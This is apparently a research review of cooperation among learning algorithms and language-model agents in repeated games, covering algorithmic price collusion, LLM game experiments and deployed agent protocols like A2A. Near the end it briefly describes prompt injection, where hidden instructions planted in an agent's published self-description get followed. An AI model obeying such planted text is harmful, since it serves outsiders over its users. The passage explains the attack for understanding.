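*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same kind of learner. In its game, Alice and Bob each have two dollars and can cooperate by putting them in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by *g*, a number between 1 and 2, and then split equally. The payoffs of the caps are equivalent to a *g* of 1.5, and a higher *g* makes defection less tempting.

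In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, the learners mostly defected when *g* was low. When *g* was high, they cooperated most of the time but occasionally lapsed into defection together. Banchio and Mantegazza explain this as a cycle. While both players cooperate, rare experiments slowly raise Alice's value for defection until she starts defecting. Bob does badly and soon defects too. Mutual defection quickly lowers both players' values for defection, but they rarely try cooperating during this phase, so their values for cooperation stay high. Both soon return to cooperation at about the same time.

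Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" and note that it resembles the cooperation of aspiration learners. The outdated value for cooperation works much like an aspiration level. Alice abandons mutual defection because its payoff is lower than what she expects from cooperating.

They prove that this cooperation is stable for some starting values if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*),

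which is about 42% for the caps. Programmers usually set the rate at 10% or less. At 10%, their formula for the caps has both players preferring cooperation 97% of the time.

The two theorems are compatible because they describe different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza keep exploration fixed and let the learning rate shrink towards zero, so that each player's values follow their average path. They assume that both players start with equal values, which then stay equal along that path. Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and let exploration shrink. Their players experiment at different times, so their values drift apart, and the table above shows how such a pair can fail to return to cooperation together.

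Real programs have neither a vanishing learning rate nor vanishing exploration, so Xu and Zhao tested Banchio and Mantegazza's formula with simulations. It had fitted well at the original settings, but it did much worse at others:

- The formula predicts more cooperation when exploration is rarer. But when Xu and Zhao cut the exploration rate from 10% to 0.001%, cooperation disappeared unless *g* was at least about 1.6, which rules out the caps.
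- The formula predicts that the discount factor makes no difference. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 greatly reduced cooperation when *g* was 1.6 or less.
- A smaller learning rate should bring the learners closer to the formula. With rare exploration, cutting it from 0.05 to 0.005 raised the *g* needed for cooperation to about 1.8.

At the lower learning rate, pairs eventually settled into defection even when *g* was 1.87 and the payoff from defecting against a cooperator was only 7% higher than the payoff from cooperating, with both measured as gains over the sucker's payoff. These results favour Xu and Zhao's account of the long run. The earlier cooperation can still matter, because a pair may not be used for long enough to reach the collapse.

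Whether cooperation lasts also depends on how learners explore. Xu and Zhao assume that a learner is about as likely to try an action that looks very bad as one that looks slightly bad. Under another common rule, Boltzmann exploration, learners seldom try actions with very low values, so cooperating players rarely test defection once its value has fallen. Xu and Zhao cite a 2024 result by Arthur Dolgopolov that mutual cooperation can be the stable outcome in some Prisoner's Dilemmas.

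### More information, less cooperation

Both papers agree that synchronous updating ends cooperation. Under this rule, a learner updates the values of both actions after every round, using the payoff that the action it did not take would have earned against its partner's move. If the partner cooperates, the learner moves its value for cooperation towards a target based on a payoff of 3 and its value for defection towards one based on 4. If the partner defects, the payoffs are 0 and 1. Defection has the higher payoff in both cases, so its value gains on that of cooperation in every round.

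Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such learners end up preferring defection. Xu and Zhao prove that a pair of them can then settle only on mutual defection, even without exploration. But to update this way, a learner has to know the payoff its other action would have given. Aspiration learners and stateless Q-learners can cooperate because they lack this information.

A market designer could therefore give learning programs more feedback. An auction site, for example, could tell every bidder what its other bids would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza show that enough feedback of this kind restores competition between the programs.

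### Bandits

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies a simpler family of learners called bandits. A bandit records the average payoff of each action and how many times it has tried that action. It doesn't account for future payoffs or the presence of an opponent. Whether two bandits learn to cooperate depends mostly on how randomly they explore.

Two identical bandit learners with no randomness always learn to cooperate. They start with the same information, so they take the same action, get the same payoff, and still have the same information. Because their actions always match, cooperation always yields 3 and defection always yields 1, so each learns that cooperation has yielded more. UCB, a widely used method that adds a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried, works this way. Two identical UCB learners end up cooperating even if they break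 ties at random, provided the bonus is large enough.

Bandit algorithms that keep exploring at a constant rate never learn to cooperate in the long run. They explore independently, so each one samples the payoff from defecting while the other cooperates.

Learners whose exploration fades may end up cooperating or defecting. The simplest kind explores at random for a set number of rounds and then commits to the action with the higher average payoff. If two such learners explore for one round, the chance that both commit to cooperation is 25%, the same as the chance that both cooperated in that round. This chance eventually falls exponentially as exploration gets longer, and by Douglas and colleagues' approximation it is well under 1% for the caps after 100 rounds.

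Douglas and colleagues explain all these results by what they call synchronicity, or how often the partner takes the same action. Suppose the partner has cooperated in a share *x* of the rounds in which a learner cooperated, and defected in a share *y* of those in which it defected. With the payoffs of the caps, the learner's average is 3*x* for cooperating and 4 − 3*y* for defecting. Cooperation looks better if

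*x* + *y* > 4/3.

For identical bandits without randomness, *x* and *y* are both 1. If the partner's choices are unrelated to the learner's own, *x* + *y* is 1, so defection looks better. In a large population whose overall behavior has settled, a new partner's action is unrelated to the learner's, so a bandit that changes partners every round should learn to defect. A bandit therefore depends even more on having a fixed partner than an aspiration learner does, since an aspiration learner may still cooperate some of the time among strangers.

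Bandits can cooperate even when they aren't identical. Douglas and colleagues simulated pairs of UCB learners with randomly chosen payoffs and different exploration settings, and 41.3% of 73,000 pairs ended up cooperating. When the settings matched but one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7% of 71,000 pairs cooperated. Small changes in the payoffs or settings could reverse the result.

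This is hard to address under competition law. In the United States, a case against colluding sellers often requires some evidence that they coordinated on purpose, and these learners have no information that a rival exists. A ban on basing prices on competitors' prices wouldn't affect bandits, which don't use those prices. Douglas and colleagues point out that if one supplier sells the same program to several sellers, the programs' similarity alone may lead to high prices, even if the supplier didn't intend it.

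### One round of recall

A Q-learner can also keep separate values for different situations. In Meylahn and Schäfer's *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026), the situation is what both players did in the last round. A round has four possible outcomes and each learner has two actions, so each learner keeps eight values. Such a learner is no longer memoryless in the sense used here, because it has a record of one round.

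Remembering one round makes the discount factor much more useful. A stateless learner adds the same estimate of future reward to its target whichever action it takes. With memory, the estimate depends on what just happened, so the learner can discover that exploiting its partner tends to make the next round worse.

Meylahn and Schäfer's learners never stop exploring, so they never settle permanently. The question is how much of their time they spend cooperating. Two strategies matter most: always defecting and win-stay, lose-shift. Meylahn and Schäfer estimate how stable each one is by finding the situation in which the values of the two actions are closest, since random fluctuations can most easily reverse the learner's preference there. Win-stay, lose-shift should be more stable if the discount factor is greater than

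2(T + P − R − S) ÷ {(1 − *ε*)[2(R − P) + *ε*(P + S − R − T)]}.

With payoffs of 10, 8, 1 and 0 and an exploration rate of 10%, the threshold for the discount factor is about 0.54. In the caps game the threshold is 1 even when exploration is negligible, so no discount factor can exceed it. Sufficiently patient win-stay, lose-shift players would lose by defecting in that game, but always defecting is still the more stable habit.

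The formula is a rule of thumb, not a theorem, so Meylahn and Schäfer checked it against 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. Its predictions of whether cooperation or defection would dominate scored between 0.85 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

So with suitable payoffs, remembering one round lets cooperation survive the constant exploration that eventually destroys it between stateless learners. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result, in which pairs of Q-learners sustained cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift when they updated slowly and gave enough weight to the future. When the learners are sellers, lasting cooperation is bad for buyers because, as Meylahn and Schäfer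 note, the harm from collusion depends on how long the high prices last as well as how high they are.

### Gradient learners and long encounters

A gradient learner adjusts its whole strategy instead of the values of single actions. For each number in the strategy, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower its payoff, then moves all the numbers slightly in the directions that raise it. Two gradient learners that keep playing each other usually end up defecting, but gradient learners in a population can do far better.

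McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 gradient learners with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In fixed pairs, the average payoff fell to slightly above 1. When the learners changed partners at random after every encounter, the average first fell and then climbed to 3, which means everyone was cooperating.

This result may not contradict the finding that aspiration learners cooperate best with a fixed partner, because McAvoy and colleagues' encounters last 10,000 rounds on average. Within an encounter, each player remembers what both players did in the last round. Its strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. When the encounter ends, the player adjusts these probabilities once and takes them to its next partner. It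 keeps no record of the old partner and doesn't need to recognise anyone.

Each encounter is therefore a long relationship in which players can reward and punish each other. Players change partners only between adjustments. The result does not cover strangers who meet for a single round, and McAvoy and colleagues leave open how much shorter the encounters could be.

A population does better than a fixed pair because it starts with a greater variety of strategies. Most learners first drift towards defection because most of their partners don't punish it, but a few learners still return cooperation and punish defection. Once defection is common, anyone who meets these reciprocators gains by becoming more cooperative, so cooperation spreads. In a fixed pair, a reciprocator can influence only one partner.

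The starting strategies are therefore crucial. If everyone began by always defecting, changing partners wouldn't help. Groups only slightly larger than two also sometimes failed to reach cooperation. The learners also need a lot of information, because they must know the payoffs and their partner's strategy to calculate the exact direction of improvement. However, McAvoy and colleagues got similar results from players who just tried a slightly different strategy against their partner and kept it if it earned a higher payoff.

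Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that the outcome can depend on whether all players learn at the same speed. Their players remember only the partner's last move, and a strategy consists of the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. At each step, each of the 2,500 players plays an endlessly repeated game with every other player, and then they all adjust their strategies at the same time. The benefit of receiving cooperation is twice the cost of cooperating.

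The players ended up always defecting when they all had a learning rate of 0.2. When their learning rates varied from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, they ended up playing a generous version of Tit for Tat that returns cooperation almost every time and forgives about half of defections.

Whether a player gains by cooperating more depends on how strongly its partner responds. Let *r* be the difference between the partner's two probabilities. Each extra act of cooperation costs *c* and brings back *r* more acts of cooperation, each worth *b*. Cooperating more is therefore profitable if

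*r* > *c*/*b*.

For the caps, a partner would have to be at least a third more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

At first, too few players respond this strongly, so everyone becomes less forgiving. Fast learners also stop returning cooperation. Some slow learners have barely changed by the time forgiveness has disappeared, so they still return cooperation, which makes it profitable for everybody else to start again. When everyone learns at the same speed, too few players still return cooperation by then.

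Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by switching the learning rates at the point where forgiveness had disappeared. Populations that had reached that point with varied rates still came to cooperate after switching to a low uniform rate, while those that had reached it with uniform rates still came to defect after switching to varied ones. The outcome depended on how many players still returned cooperation when the rates were switched.

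Varied learning rates also helped populations recover cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin randomly disturbed the strategies of cooperating populations in 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with uniform rates. The populations with varied rates always returned to cooperation, and those with uniform rates never did.

Cooperation still requires a large enough benefit relative to its cost, although more varied learning rates lower the benefit required. Small random errors in the adjustments also led populations with uniform learning rates to cooperate, probably because the errors too preserve some variety. An isolated pair with the same errors still ended up defecting. Russell and colleagues studied policy-gradient learners that don't react to a partner's last move, and these learners could cooperate only when they had the option to leave.

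## How language-model agents treat partners they cannot identify

A gradient learner adjusts its strategy after each encounter and uses the adjusted strategy with its next partner. Companies also train language models with gradient methods, but they normally finish training a model before deploying it. After that, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, stay fixed, even if a defector exploits it.

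As a language model plays a repeated game, the text in its context window changes. That text is everything the model can use to produce its next output. The prompt usually states the payoffs, and the experimenter adds the moves after each round. In the tournament described in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), for example, models received the earlier turns as chat messages. A model can respond to this record only while it remains in the context window.

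A language model with fixed weights isn't an aspiration learner. During a game it has more information than an aspiration learner, since it has the payoff table and a word-for-word record of its partner's moves. But it keeps nothing from the payoffs of earlier games, not even the changed tendency to cooperate that an aspiration learner would keep. If it meets a stranger in a fresh context with the same prompt, it is as likely to cooperate as it was before its first game.

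### Staying after good payoffs, shifting after bad ones

A model could still behave like an aspiration learner within a single context, by repeating actions that earned high payoffs and dropping those that earned low ones. The closest test is in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), where five commercial models each played 2,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves. The researchers compared each player's moves with four rules: always cooperating, always defecting, Tit for Tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. When no rule fitted exactly, they used a small neural network to identify the one the moves most resembled.

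Of the players labelled win-stay, lose-shift, 97.1% had made moves that fitted none of the four rules, so although some play looked a little like win-stay, lose-shift, hardly any of it followed the rule. Han and colleagues also report that a model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, whereas a win-stay, lose-shift player's next move depends only on whether the two matched. The experiment itself might have led the models to repeat their moves, though, because every prompt included the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", which stayed the same throughout the game.

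Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open-weight models in 30-round games against programmed opponents, some generous and some exploitative, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They compared each model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation with its rate after it had cooperated and its partner had defected. The rate was lower in the second case by 93 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 47 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 14 for Gemma-3-12B and 9 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 28 points higher, the reverse of what an aspiration learner would do.

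Qwen3-8B's reaction fits aspiration-based updating and Tit for Tat equally well. The two rules differ only after the player has defected, and the comparison in *SODE* doesn't cover that case.

Qwen3-8B's written reasoning suggests what Bendor and colleagues call belief learning, rather than satisficing. In one sample, the model assigns its opponent a probability *p* of cooperating and calculates average payoffs of 3*p* for cooperating and 4*p* + 1 for defecting. It defects because 4*p* + 1 is always larger.

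Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best payoff in one round may not lead to the highest total. With this addition, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The sentence had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B. It could not have affected an aspiration learner, which responds only to payoffs.

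Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found similar reasoning in larger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They analysed nearly 32,000 explanations that the models gave for their moves and concluded that the models considered how long the game would last and what strategy the opponent was probably using. An aspiration learner's rule does not take either of these into account.

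An agent's moves alone may not show why it made them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier finding that GPT-4 switched to permanent defection after a single bad round, even if its partner went back to cooperating. Deliberate punishment would explain these moves, but so would total reactions and an aspiration level between S and P, because the payoff from mutual defection would satisfy such a player.

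A better test would show the model only the payoffs it receives, not the payoff table or its partner's moves, much as Sidowski did with people. In all the experiments here, the model is told the payoffs in advance, so the results give little reason to think language models are aspiration learners, though the experiments weren't designed to test this.

### Disposition or adjustment

A language model may cooperate with a stranger because training gave it a disposition to cooperate, or because it is adjusting to outcomes earlier in the same context. It can also respond to the rules in its prompt before it receives any payoff.

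We can't tell these apart by watching two copies that always cooperate, since neither ever meets a defection. Gao and Raffo (2026) ran into this problem in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. They had five small open-weight models play 100 rounds for the payoffs of the caps. In one condition, a model kept the same partner and saw their full history, while in the other, the prompt said that its partner would change and gave no history with any particular partner. In the comparison experiment with humans, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both conditions. From fixed to changing partners, Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell from 93% to 88%, and Phi Mini's rose from 28% to 50%.

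This suggests a disposition that depends little on whether the partners will meet again. However, the cooperative choice was always "blue", which the prompt listed first, and the model had to answer with a single letter. A model that preferred the first option would look like a perfect cooperator. Each condition also seems to have run only once per model.

Programmed partners make it easier to see whether a model adjusts its play. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 13 fixed strategies as opponents, including always-defect and win-stay-lose-shift, so that every model faced the same set. If a model plays the same way against a constant defector and a constant cooperator, it isn't adjusting to outcomes.

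Another approach is to create a situation where cooperation can't benefit the players. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*. A player who contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*. On average, the group is therefore better off reaching the target only if *p* is above one half.

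The five models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When six copies of a model played together, four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and every unit contributed was lost. Neither caution nor concern for the group can justify contributing in that case, so this is good evidence that these models contribute by default.

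The default didn't come from misunderstanding the game. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which of the two plans had the higher average payoff at a given risk, but they kept contributing about the same amount. The models also responded poorly to their partners. When five programmed partners never contributed, the target was out of reach, yet no model consistently contributed nothing.

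The original prompt never stated the player's goal and said that the group "must" reach the target. More neutral wording made little difference, but when Huynh and colleagues stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered, most of the models contributed less at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its full share at high risk.

This game provides less evidence about learning from payoffs, because players receive none until it ends. Until then, a model can respond only to the stated risk and the other players' contributions.

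The same model can cooperate at different rates depending on the scale of the payoffs and the wording of the prompt. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in their Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory this changes nothing, and it wouldn't affect Macy and Flache's players if their aspirations changed in proportion. But Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91%, and GPT-5.4 Nano's between 44% and 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5's varied much less, between 37% and 45%. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 also cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative, which the researchers could not explain.

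### Single encounters and changing partners

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting models to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points. Each model faced every combination of opponents in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other.

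In single encounters, all the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved under each arrangement, averaged over all four games. The figure would be 0% if everyone defected and 100% if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
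|---|---|
| Single encounter | 7% |
| Same partner, repeated | 59% |
| New partner each round, with that partner's record | 32% |
| New partner each round, with the records of its past partners too | 23% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% |

In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and players saw the last three rounds. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two patient GRIM players could sustain cooperation whenever that chance was above 50%. The same models that defected in single encounters responded to the prospect of meeting again.

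Records of strangers' conduct worked much less well. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Information about a partner's past partners lowered the gain further, even though it should help a player recognise justified defections.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the single-encounter result and the needless contributions that Huynh and colleagues found. Tewolde and colleagues gave every model a selfish goal, and the contributions in Huynh and colleagues' study also fell when the prompt included one. A deployed agent's behavior could therefore depend as much on the user's instructions as on the disposition it acquired in training.

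Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others. The share of the possible gain rose from 59% to 99% with repeated partners and fell from 7% to 2% with single encounters. Only the mix of models changed, so a population of agents can become more or less cooperative even though every agent in it has fixed weights.

The societies in *SODE* come closer to repeated play without recognition. Each had five agents running the same model, and in every episode each pair played a match of exactly ten rounds. Agents saw the moves in their current match and an anonymous record of earlier matches, but couldn't tell whether they had met their partner before.

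In some societies, Jung and colleagues prompted two of the five agents to be patient, forgiving cooperators. The effect on the other three agents depended on their model. Compared with a society without forgiving agents, cooperation rose by 14 percentage points among those running Qwen3-8B and by 12 points among those running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It hardly changed with Olmo-3-7B-Think, and it fell by 9 points with Gemma-3-12B and by 12 points with Llama-3.1-8B.

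Reciprocity alone could explain the increases, and it is a simpler explanation than goodwill spreading between strangers. Each ordinary agent had four partners, two of whom were forgiving. If it merely returned cooperation in those two matches, its average would rise even if it treated everyone else as before. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to see how ordinary agents behaved in the first round with a new partner, or in matches with each other.

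*SODE* also includes single encounters with strangers. When the prompt gave the partner's reputation, the three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with highly rated partners than with poorly rated ones, compared with 37 points for the other two models. Without any information about the partner, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the others 20%. This last comparison is weak because only ten of the 1,010 trials were of that kind.

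### Strangers and rival teams

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) asked whether competition between groups makes models more cooperative with unknown partners. They divided six copies of a model into two teams of three. In one tournament, each copy played every other copy and tried to maximise its own score. In another, the copies played only the rival team and tried to maximise their team's score. In the third, they played every other copy and pursued both goals. In the first round of each match, the prompt described the opponent and its team as unknown.

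The table shows how often each model cooperated in that first round:

| Model | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Tonini and Galke call this one-shot cooperation, but it is the first move of a match that could last several rounds, so the agents might be cooperating to do better in later rounds.

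The stated goals could also explain why Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated more. In the combined tournament, two of a player's five opponents were teammates. With the payoffs in the prompt (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total, from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. An unknown opponent might be a teammate, so cooperation made more sense than in the other tournaments. When players met only rivals, neither model cooperated more than it did without teams.

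Unlike the others, these agents carry a written plan from one partner to the next. Every five rounds, the model reviewed all its past matches and revised the plan, which it then used to choose its moves. Such a plan could let an agent with fixed weights adjust to outcomes across a series of strangers, as an aspiration learner does. The experiment didn't include agents without a plan, so we can't tell how much the plan contributed.

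### When history helps and when it hurts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds a model could see. They tested seven open-weight models in four games. Copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and the prompt told them to aim for long-term rewards. In most of the experiments, the models had to write out their reasoning before choosing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated this often:

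| Model | No past rounds visible | 1 round | 5 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 99% | 36% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 100% | 94% | 85% |

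One visible round was enough for the models to cooperate almost completely. Six of the seven earned exactly the payoff for unbroken mutual cooperation, so they must have cooperated in the first round too, when there was presumably nothing to see yet. The models may have been reacting to something in the prompt, perhaps an indication that the partner could respond to a defection, rather than learning from what they saw.

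Reasoning also made a large difference. With no past rounds visible, five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when they answered immediately. One of them, Gemma-3-12B, cooperated only 3% of the time when it reasoned first. But Llama-3.3-70B, also answering immediately, contributed every time in the public goods game and defected every time in the trust game. Any disposition a model gets from training can therefore depend on the game and on whether the model reasons before answering.

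Longer histories reduced cooperation more in the other games. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 75% with two visible rounds to 4% with 80. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation fell from 100% with one visible round to 7% with 80. Overall, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the trust game but replaced most of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, and most when only two real rounds were left. The models were therefore responding mainly to the defections recorded in the prompt rather than to its length, which is clear evidence that they adjust within a context.

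Language-model agents that read a transcript adjust differently from aspiration learners. Mutual defection gives a learner with moderate aspirations a payoff below its aspiration level, which makes it more likely to cooperate. For an agent reading a transcript, twenty rounds of mutual defection are evidence that the partner will defect again. An aspiration learner's state also changes with every new payoff, so an old defection gradually loses its influence, whereas a transcript preserves it word for word until it drops out of the visible history.

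These results fit reasonably well with *CoopEval*, where repetition helped a great deal. Its players saw only two to four past rounds, and within that range the exact number hardly affected cooperation with a fixed partner. In *The Memory Curse*, the models that did worse with long histories typically cooperated most when they saw five rounds or fewer. Players can respond to a defection with only a short record, and a longer one can keep them from cooperating again afterwards.

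When partners changed in *CoopEval*, models tended to cooperate less if they were shown more of a stranger's past, even within the range of two to four rounds. They also tended to cooperate less when future rounds were more likely, although in theory this should make cooperation more attractive. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly, but that wouldn't explain the effect of future rounds.

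Further training can change how a model responds to its history. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences from the public goods game. When the model could see 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose in two games that weren't in the training examples, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers chose the examples for the reasoning they contained, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned just to cooperate.

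### How old the tested models are

Models' willingness to cooperate seems to have changed between generations. Tonini and Galke cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single encounters, nearly twice as often as people. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that in repeated games, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 were more inclined to cooperate than people. The newer models in *CoopEval* almost always defect in single encounters, at least when prompted to maximise their own points.

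Those newer models date from 2025. The most recent ones in any of these experiments are probably GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Huynh and colleagues chose because companies might use models like these to run many agents at once. New studies sometimes use older models. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* appeared in November 2026, but its main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is from 2025.

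None of these experiments included the flagship models released in late 2026. The shift from GPT-3.5 to the models in *CoopEval* suggests that the latest models would also defect against strangers if told to maximise their own points, but this prediction is weak because prompts, payoff scales and written reasoning have large effects on the results.

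## Which of the conditions deployed AI agents meet

These experiments usually give a model the payoffs and only a few moves to choose from. A deployed agent is more likely to be told to book a trip or find a supplier, and it may deal with another company's agent along the way. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online.

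The results for aspiration learners suggest that two such learners could come to cooperate without recognising each other if each carries a state from one encounter to the next, they keep meeting, mutual cooperation satisfies both, they make few mistakes, and they react strongly enough to outcomes. Technical documents and recent research show how far AI agent software meets these conditions. Any conclusion about how AI agents would behave is an inference, because the theorems are about players who have two actions and see their payoff after every round.

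### A surviving state and a returning partner

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an "instance" as a context window together with its user, which is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same model don't affect each other unless they interact or share something, such as the user's bank account. If a partner cheats one instance, the next one starts out just as likely to cooperate, unless the developer passes information on to it.

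Developers usually pass on a record of work. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents built by different companies give each other tasks. Each task has an identifier, a status and a history. Ghumare (2026) writes in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that the software keeps tasks in temporary memory by default, so they disappear when the server restarts, and recommends a database for anything customers use.

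A permanent task history affects an agent's next encounter only if somebody puts it into the model's context or trains the model on it, so it isn't the kind of state an aspiration learner has. A developer could supply that state quite easily with a file that holds a tendency to cooperate and an aspiration level. The agent's software would read the file before each encounter and update it afterwards.

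Repeated meetings are most likely inside a company, where the same purchasing agent and warehouse agent might deal with each other thousands of times. In *ERC-8004*, which proposes a system for agents that don't know each other, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wrote that the A2A protocol operated within organisational boundaries and assumed trust between the two agents.

An agent can also return to an outside partner by saving the partner's web address. But the service at that address might answer every request with a fresh instance. The agent would then be dealing with the same company but, for aspiration learning, a new partner, because nothing the agent did last time would have changed this instance's tendency to cooperate.

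Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed for agents that work together without access to each other's internal state, so an agent may be unable to tell what state its partner is in. This does not in itself prevent aspiration learning, because an aspiration learner does not use its partner's state.

### Satisfaction, mistakes and reactions

Some instructions to agents contain something like an aspiration level. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of a request for a flight that costs less than a certain amount, so any flight below that price is good enough. A request for the cheapest possible flight sets no such level. Neither does an instruction to maximise points, and the newer models in *CoopEval* nearly always defected in single encounters when given that instruction.

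A standard helps only if it is in the right range. With the payoffs of the caps, it has to be between 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and a user who sets a budget has no reason to know either number. The agent must also be able to see how well it did. If a supplier's agent marks a task as completed, that shows it has delivered something, but the work may turn out weeks later to be poor.

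Agents can make mistakes that the two-action models don't describe. In a prompt injection, for example, an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Ghumare mentions that attackers can put such instructions in the description an agent publishes about itself. Mistakes can also come from ordinary message delivery, because A2A allows the same notification to arrive more than once. A badly written learner could then count one disappointing payoff twice and become less cooperative than it should.

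If an agent's tendency to cooperate comes from its underlying model's weights, an update to that model could also act as a mistake, replacing the tendency much as a tremble does in the formal model of Bendor and colleagues. Those trembles affect players separately, but an update changes every copy of the AI model at once. If both partners use that model, the update could end their cooperation. It could also get them out of mutual defection, which some pairs can leave only if both change together.

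The last condition, a strong enough reaction, fails between encounters for any agent with fixed weights and nothing new in its context. It can hold during a long encounter, but the experiments in *SODE* suggest that this depends on the model.

### Agents that start afresh with every task

An agent that loses its state after each task can still learn during the task. Suppose two agents each toss a coin for their first move and then follow win-stay, lose-shift. If they make no mistakes, they cooperate half the time in the first two rounds and always from the third round on. They therefore cooperate 90% of the time in a ten-round task, but only 50% of the time in a task with one or two rounds, however many tasks they do together.

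Macy and Flache's players need much longer tasks, because they must wait for a lucky run. Many agent tasks consist of one request and one result, which leaves no time for any such learning. Whether the agent cooperates then depends on its training and prompt.

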